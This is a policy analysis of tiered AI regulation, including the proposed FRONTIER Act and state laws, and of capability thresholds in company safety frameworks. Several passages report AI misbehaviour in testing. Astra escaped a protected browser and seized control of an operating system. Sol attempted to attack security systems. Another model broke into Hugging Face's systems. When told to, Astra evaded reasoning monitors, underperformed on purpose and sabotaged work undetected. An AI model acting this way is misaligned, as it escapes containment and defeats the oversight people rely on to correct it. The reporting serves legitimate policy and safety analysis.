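Suppose a company's framework requires restrictions on a model only if it scores at least 90% on a test of dangerous biology. The company releases a model without restrictions after it scores 80%. The auditor would find that the company had followed its framework, but the verification body could conclude that 90% was too high and recommend a lower threshold. In the middle tier, the only check on a lenient threshold would be the minimum requirements for frameworks, which a new under secretary of commerce would write. A company in the top tier would need both the audit and the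 verification, because each tier adds to the duties of the tier below.

The verification body would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the body would then have seven days to judge whether the plans were adequate. If the body learned something that made an earlier finding wrong, it would have to report that within a week. The body would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

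The company would choose which licensed body to hire, so a body might be tempted to go easy on its client. The bill tries to prevent this through government licensing. The government would revoke a body's license if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the body had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. However, the bill protects the bodies from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the fear of losing a license would have to be their main reason to be strict.

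Under the standard they would apply, a company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $10 billion, so it would pass if it brought society $50 billion in benefits but fail if it brought $5 billion. The standard is therefore more permissive toward popular models, and the verification body would have to estimate benefits, which safety experts have no special knowledge of.

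None of the three tiers prevents a company from releasing a model. A company that moves up a tier must deal with added paperwork, an auditor or a verification body, but it can keep selling its products. These steps are much smaller than the one between tiers 2 and 3 in the Future of Life Institute's schedule, where a company could lose its product.

#### The bill's effect on state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies for violations.

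The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an administration that prefers light rules could veto any bill. Until Congress passes a law, the state laws stay in force.

### Emergency orders for any tier

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model above 10²⁶ operations after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is separate from the tiers and would apply regardless of the developer's size. It resembles an override, since one severe danger is enough to bring the heaviest restriction on a company in the lowest tier.

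The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A company that violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could face up to ten years in prison.

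Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge deciding whether the danger was real. That is a heavy loss if the order was a mistake, though a court case might last longer than the emergency.

These orders would still depend on the compute line. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the secretary could not issue an order for a similar model unless it used more than 30 times as much compute. The government might have more freedom to restrict a model below the line than one above it. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model above the line because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not limit their use of other laws against models below the line.

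### What company size measures

A legislature has good reasons to consider a company's size. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in yearly revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million 10%. A size threshold also keeps the number of covered companies small enough for a new office to supervise. California's law requires the officials who review its definitions to consider whether a company can work out its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue works well as a simple, verifiable test because accountants already measure it.

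A company would also have trouble staying under a revenue line, since it would have to turn away customers. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $520 million and keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Staying at $500 million would cost it $6 million, which makes sense only if the upper level's duties cost more than that. Splitting into affiliated companies wouldn't get it under the line either, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue.

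The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer close to the line might delay a large contract from December to January to move the revenue into the next year, much as banks shrink their balance sheets at year-end. The FRONTIER Act makes this less useful by using a 36-month total and checking it on the first day of every month.

The larger problem is that size does not measure what a model can do. The table shows how the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would apply to five invented developers.

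| Invented developer | Training operations | Revenue last year | AI spending in 36 months | Level in the state laws | Tier in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with nothing for sale | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $6 billion | Lower | Lowest |
| Growing startup | 2 × 10²⁶ | $150 million | $3 billion | Lower | Middle |
| Retailer with a small AI division | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | $800 million | Upper | Lowest |
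| Leading AI company | 10²⁷ | $30 billion | $50 billion | Upper | Top |
| Small firm with very efficient methods | 6 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $200 million | None | None |

The most worrying case under the FRONTIER Act is a research lab with no revenue. A company moves up a level only if it passes both the spending and revenue thresholds, so such a lab could spend $6 billion without moving up. It would not need a safety framework or an audit, and it would not have to publish a report until it released a model, so its main duty would be to report serious incidents. A lab that used powerful models only to build better ones could stay in this position for years, unless the secretary learned of an imminent danger and issued an order.

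Congress could fix this by letting either amount move a company up, but the retailer would then move into the top tier because of its grocery business. It would be better to use AI spending alone for the middle tier. The research lab and the startup would then need a framework, and the retailer would not.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may similarly earn little from them, so it could stay in a low tier even though it can never take the model back. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a major change that may require a new public report, but this does not move the developer to a higher tier.

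The small firm escapes both systems, whatever its model can do. The Carnegie Endowment also mentions smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. California's lawmakers knew about this gap, and their law states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that a line drawn too broadly imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models.

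A legislature could reduce the gap with a short, cheap set of tests for dangerous abilities, given to models from companies below the compute line. A small firm whose model scored high would move into the reporting tier. The government could pay for any expensive follow-up tests, but the firm would still have the tier's duties.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed its own draft bill in October 2026, which combines a compute line with a harm threshold for blocking a model. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected to the compute line.

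The compute and harm thresholds have different purposes, so an objection to one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Compute is a poor reason to block a model, but it is more useful for deciding which models officials should examine. If Congress kept only the harm threshold, officials would still need a way to find models that might exceed it. They could use test scores or AI spending instead, but both would also misidentify some models, and developers could find ways to stay under either line.

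### Federal review without a published line

The federal government already reviews some models before release, without a law that sets out tiers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

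Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. That description is reasonable because a company that has seen the government force a competitor's product off the market will not feel free to refuse a review. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

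One advantage of a secret line is that companies cannot design a model to fit just under it. Nvidia could build the H20 chip because it knew the exact limits on processing power. Officials without a fixed line can also react to a new danger immediately, as they did with the Fable 5 jailbreak.

But developers lose the ability to plan. Under the state laws, a company can calculate its level before it starts training. Under the federal review, it may not know whether officials will ask for access, what they will test, or what result would lead them to object. The federal review has the least public explanation of these requirements, and it can also be the most expensive. If a finished model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, holding it back for 30 days would cost $300 million in revenue, or 300 times the maximum fine for a first violation in any of the three states.

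The public also can't check whether the government treats companies equally. If officials cleared one company's model in five days and held a competitor's for 30, the second model might be more dangerous, or the first company might have better political connections. Outsiders would need to know the standard to tell which explanation was true. Researchers needed the public boundaries between the bands to show that banks were shrinking at year-end.

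Secrecy may also make companies less open with the government. A developer that doesn't know which test result will delay its product has a reason to run fewer tests or share only the results it must. If the standard were published, the developer could at least see that an ordinary problem would lead to a repair and not a ban.

The government could keep its test questions secret but publish which models it reviews, which dangers it looks for, how long a review may take, and how a company can appeal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work somewhat like this. They have no numerical line for danger beyond the definition of a catastrophe, but the secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders with sensitive details removed, and tell Congress about every order within three days.

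The bill would also make it harder to repeat what happened to Anthropic. If officials restricted a model above the compute line because of an imminent catastrophic risk but did not use an emergency order, the restriction would be unenforceable and the company could sue. Officials could try to avoid this by giving another reason, such as an ordinary export concern or a serious but not imminent danger. A court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

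## Intermediate levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers publish their own schedules of safeguards, usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic adopted the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A framework lists dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds for them. Each threshold is a level of one ability at which the company must have certain safeguards in place.

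OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory rate each danger separately and do not use a composite score, so a model can be at different levels for different dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra reached the company's top level for cyberattacks and the level below that for biological and chemical weapons. It reached neither level for speeding up AI research.

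### From four levels to two at OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) began with four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its worst rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. It could continue developing a model only if that rating was high or lower. Moving from low to medium therefore did not change what the company could do.

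In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work. This was a fair description, since the levels carried no duties, but outsiders had been able to use them to see that a model was getting closer to a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it opens a new route, for example by helping an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

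At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model during development. Before releasing a model that reaches this level for weapons or cyberattacks, it must also have safeguards against misuse. At the Critical level, it must also control the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's main duty below High is testing. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a result that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. An internal group of safety leaders then decides whether it has, or asks for more evidence, and OpenAI's leadership has the final say. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before anyone has decided whether it has crossed it.

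OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached the High level for biology. It based most of the indicative thresholds on the 80th percentile of experts' results.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
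| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra often refused questions it might have been able to answer, so OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which moved Astra above the threshold on a third test. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, while noting that laboratory trials with real people might change this conclusion. Astra did not pass any of the four tests for Critical, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards and added no further ones for biology.

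In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered the 2025 version clearer than the old one, but objected that it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. Without such a requirement, a company whose model crosses a threshold can add a weak filter and declare the risk acceptable.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

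On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity for Astra, the first model to reach that point. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, Astra had escaped from a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to take full control of it. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the company released the model two days later.

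OpenAI slowed development considerably during these weeks but did not halt it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause followed a separate event in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

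OpenAI can argue that it worked out the necessary safeguards during August, as the rule requires. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, so outsiders had no Critical standard, written in advance, for judging the safeguards.

The safeguards seem to have improved Astra's behavior, though monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

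One of OpenAI's main safeguards became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI disclosed these results and also found that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

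The threshold led OpenAI to begin the new controls 25 days before it was sure they were necessary, but it did not give outsiders a say in whether the controls were sufficient. There is also a dispute about who inside the company does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes the company's reply that the team still exists.

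### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic modeled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Each level had its own security and deployment measures.

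Anthropic's original safety levels were close to a set of bands, except that one dangerous ability was enough to move a model up a level. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined the levels as packages of safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine which package a model needed.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with Level 2 safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had crossed one, Anthropic needed Level 3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to check that the model did not need stronger ones. The policy had no separate set of safeguards for a model close to a threshold that might not have crossed it.

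When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company had not established that the model could give a beginner serious help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. As a precaution, Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the model's weights. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at Level 2.

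The evaluation group METR notes in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that OpenAI and Google made similar decisions that summer about ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. When in doubt, all three companies moved the model to a higher level, as Caputo and colleagues' safety buffer would do. This also lets a company release a model with the stronger safeguards without waiting months for a laboratory trial.

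Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the upper one covers models that could help much more capable groups make new ones. The upper threshold began in March 2025 as one for models that could substantially help the weapons program of a state with moderate resources. Anthropic's leading models have been between the two thresholds since Opus 4. The company keeps the lower threshold's safeguards on these models while it tests whether they have reached the upper one.

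Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy again in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In August 2026, it said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

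### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model at one of these levels could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

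Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level on its early-warning tests. The alert should go off early enough that the model cannot reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If a model's score on a cyberattack test rises by 4 points a month and the company tests every three months, the threshold has to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If the score starts rising twice as fast, the company must either widen this gap to 24 points or test twice as often.

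In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An alert therefore works as an intermediate level with its own duties, but those duties fall on the company's staff, and customers may notice no difference.

Google DeepMind has also reduced the number of levels. Its first framework, from May 2024, had one biology level for models that could help amateurs make known threats and another for models that could help experts make new ones. The February 2025 version replaced these with a single level, just before Anthropic added its second level. With one level, the company has less to test and explain, but it has no rule for a model that far exceeds it.

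### Yellow and red lines

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a joint framework that names the middle level and sets a rule for it. Each danger has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk.

| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green, below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuing monitoring |
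| Yellow, between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red, above the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

The framework places a model according to its abilities, where people will use it, and who might misuse it, which brings the framework closer to tiers based on expected harm.

The laboratory applied the lines to a range of leading models in a technical report in the summer of 2025. None crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them on biological and chemical risks. All were in the green zone for uncontrolled AI research and for cyberattacks, though newer models are much better at cyberattacks than those tested.

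The yellow line is the clearest intermediate level in any of these frameworks, because crossing it changes how a developer may deploy a model. It is less clear how binding the line is, because most of the models in the report belonged to other companies, which had not agreed to the lines and did not have to act on the results. A broader group of Chinese and foreign experts has since supported the general idea. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

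### Thresholds for AI research and autonomy

The thresholds for AI research come closest to a general capability score. A model that does the work of an AI researcher has to program, reason, read, plan and learn from failed experiments, and these skills are useful in most other mental work. These thresholds still differ from AGI, because a model that cannot hear or see would lose many points on the AGI score but might be an excellent researcher.

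| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Anthropic (March 2025) | Fully automates entry-level AI research | Dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Has made AI progress much faster than in the past | Fully automates any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

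OpenAI's lower threshold requires only better security, to prevent theft of the model. The upper one requires a halt to development until the company has specified suitable safeguards. One indicator for the upper threshold is producing new model generations five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that waited three months to confirm the faster pace would build about three more generations in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledges this problem by calling speed a lagging indicator and including research skill as a leading one.

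METR's sample framework has a threshold that outsiders could check more easily. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast. The developer would then have to tell the government and the public about this ability. Before using the model internally, the developer would also need a board and an outside organization to approve its argument that the model will not sabotage the company.

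No AI company wants its model to be good at designing pathogens, but companies have mixed motives about automating AI research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. If OpenAI succeeds, it may reach its own Critical threshold, and its framework would then require it to stop just as the investment began to produce returns.

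#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI has no High or Critical threshold for autonomy in general. Its 2023 framework had a category for autonomy, but in 2025 OpenAI kept only the part on AI self-improvement as a full category. It moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, to a list of subjects for further research.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards for such models, including protection against misaligned behavior (harmful actions that nobody asked for) before large-scale internal use. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law by releasing the model without that protection.

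OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The framework's list of safeguards does not mention autonomy as a condition, but its description of the risk refers to strong cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. With no measured threshold for autonomy, OpenAI had to judge for itself whether the condition applied.

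### Did companies move their thresholds?

Persuasion is the example critics cite most often. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium for persuasion when the company stopped rating it in April 2025. The next level, high, would have blocked their release. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not fit its definition of severe harm.

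In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was not convinced by OpenAI's argument. He pointed out that the old critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could surely cause severe harm however society responded. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model at the medium level, but it does not explain why the company needed to remove the higher levels too.

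Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The threshold of dangerous abilities that triggers the standard did not change, but the standard became easier to meet.

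Its threshold for AI research changed in a similar way. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring so well on automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show the model was below the lower threshold. The company surveyed 16 employees instead, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Later that month, the rewritten policy replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with one for models that have enough access and independence to sabotage important work. The ability to sabotage work is arguably closer to the real danger than the ability to do a particular job, but Anthropic made the change just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below the old threshold.

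The same rewrite weakened the policy's most demanding promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The 2026 version no longer firmly commits the company to pausing if competitors keep developing their models, because Anthropic believes that a pause by the more careful companies could leave the least careful ones in the lead.

GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. It added that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Honesty helps because governments might otherwise rely on a pause that would never happen. But readers of earlier versions of Anthropic's framework had good reason to think the company would pause on its own.

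OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

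Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds. They wrote the first ones in 2023, before anyone had seen the models that would reach them, and some were bound to be wrong. Several revisions also made the frameworks stricter or more detailed. For example, Anthropic added its upper weapons threshold in 2025, and OpenAI began to consider misaligned behavior during internal use.

The companies have acted differently at lower and upper thresholds. At the lower ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added filters and security before they had proof, and could keep selling their models. At the upper ones, where the original rules called for a pause or a halt, Anthropic softened its promise and OpenAI worked out what its rule required only after Astra had reached the threshold. There are only a few cases, and the companies were learning as they went. Still, the earlier calculations would predict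 this difference, because a company has much more to gain from rewriting a rule that stops its work than one that adds a filter.

California law now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can still move a threshold before a model reaches it.

### OpenAI's proposal for general limits

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested adding something much closer to bands on a general score. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported on a plan by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they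 had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI has in mind a measure called perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's predictions of the next word or word-piece are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Developers can measure perplexity during training, well before they have a finished product to test, and a regulator could make cheating harder by testing models on secret text.

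Like other general scores, perplexity does not show which dangerous abilities a model has, so companies would still need separate thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. It also does not measure abilities that a model gains from later training or from the software around it.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the call for "evolving limits", which could rise with every new model. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more substantial, because it could hold a developer at one threshold until it had evidence to go further. For that to work, someone other than the developer would have to set the thresholds and judge the evidence.

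## How fast models pass through bands, and how rules keep up

Bands help a regulator only if models stay in each one long enough for officials to read the reports and respond. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score crosses a 5-point band in a little over four months and rises about 7 points during a 180-day notice period.

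### How long a band lasts

The rate has changed before. Epoch AI finds that the best models without built-in reasoning gained only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster trend began when OpenAI released models that work through a problem step by step before answering. If a legislature had used the old rate to design bands lasting ten months, models would have passed through each band in four months.

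The AGI score has risen at a similar pace, though this estimate uses only two results. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 did 29 months earlier, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that rate, the leading model would take about two years to pass through one of the 25-point bands in the invented schedule. The points for long-term memory could take longer to gain.

Progress may have sped up again in 2026. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index, on which its models score higher than on the public one. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on this version in June and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November. At that rate, about 23 points a year, models would pass through a 5-point band in less than three months. But over a period as short as five months, one strong release can change the rate a great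 deal.

AI's help with research could make scores rise faster. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI is making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Scores will not necessarily rise 1.9 times as fast, because better models also depend on chips and on experiments that take time to run.

How fast models pass through bands also depends on what the law measures. OpenAI's proposed limits would use pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index, mostly because of training after pretraining. A schedule based on loss could have put both models in one band, even though the gap between their scores equals about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year.

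机器之心 reports that METR found the loss of OpenAI's models falling 4 to 10 times as fast in 2026 as before, without a similar acceleration on the Epoch index. Models would have passed through bands based on loss much faster than through bands based on the index.

### Bands that a release can skip

The record score on the index rises in jumps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new models broke the record 12 times, by about 2 points on average and 6 at most. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* then reported that Fable 5.2 had raised it from 169 to 174. If 2-point bands had started at 170, 172 and 174, the record would have skipped the first two.

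Each company has to meet the duties for its own models, and its best score can rise in larger jumps than the overall record. Google's best model scored 146 in June 2025, and its next model to set a record, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153 that November. Google would have skipped a band from 147 to 152. A developer that skips a band has to take on two sets of duties at once, and the regulator never receives the reports it expected from the skipped band.

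Narrow bands also make it harder to tell which band a model is in. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than a 5-point band. Scores can also change after a release, by a few points according to Globaia, a website that tracks the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. At the usual rate of progress, a 3-point gain takes 11 weeks.

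For this index, 10 points is therefore a sensible minimum width. Such a band would be wider than the uncertainty in most leading models' scores and wider than the jumps described above. At the current rate, models would take almost nine months to cross it. This minimum limits how finely a legislature can divide duties, even if the earlier cost calculations favor many lines.

A model can pass through a band without becoming much better at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

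### Deadlines for crossing a line

The table converts the waiting periods in several rules into points on the Epoch index, at 14 points a year.

| Rule | Period | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the European Commission | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| First safety framework under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days | 3.5 points |
| Delay before a new FRONTIER Act threshold applies | 180 days | 7 points |
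| California's review of its definitions | 1 year | 14 points |
| FRONTIER Act's review of its thresholds | Up to 2 years | 28 points |

In the EU, a provider's two weeks to notify the Commission begin when its model meets the compute condition or when the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model before it is trained.

The EU's Code of Practice also asks providers to forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to explain their assumptions. For example, if a provider's best model scores 48% on a laboratory test and the next tier starts at 60%, the provider would reach that tier in six months at a gain of 2 points a month. If the gain could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points a month, the forecast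 should be three to twelve months.

A forecast like this needs a numerical threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the upper threshold for biological weapons, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. Without a number, outsiders cannot estimate how far away a threshold is, however good the test data.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must publish a safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying for the middle tier or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever is later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within two months in 2026. A company moving that quickly could release several models before its first framework was due. The grace period applies only once, since the framework must then cover all the company's models above the compute line.

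The bill's spending test can take much longer to trigger. A startup that spends $50 million a month on AI would take 20 months to reach the $1 billion required for the middle tier. The best score would rise by about 23 points in that time.

### Lines that an agency revises

The simplest way to keep a schedule current is to let officials change its thresholds. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because any fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. It may include large models that have proved harmless, miss small ones that better methods have made dangerous, or do both.

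Some leading models already fall below the 10²⁶ line. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a line of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects a lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is unusually efficient.

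The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic is still above the line as a company. But Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

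The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. It would require them to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient methods and hardware. Greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

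A notice period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties. Because every change under the bill would remove companies from a tier, its 180-day delay would only keep them under duties that officials had already decided they did not need.

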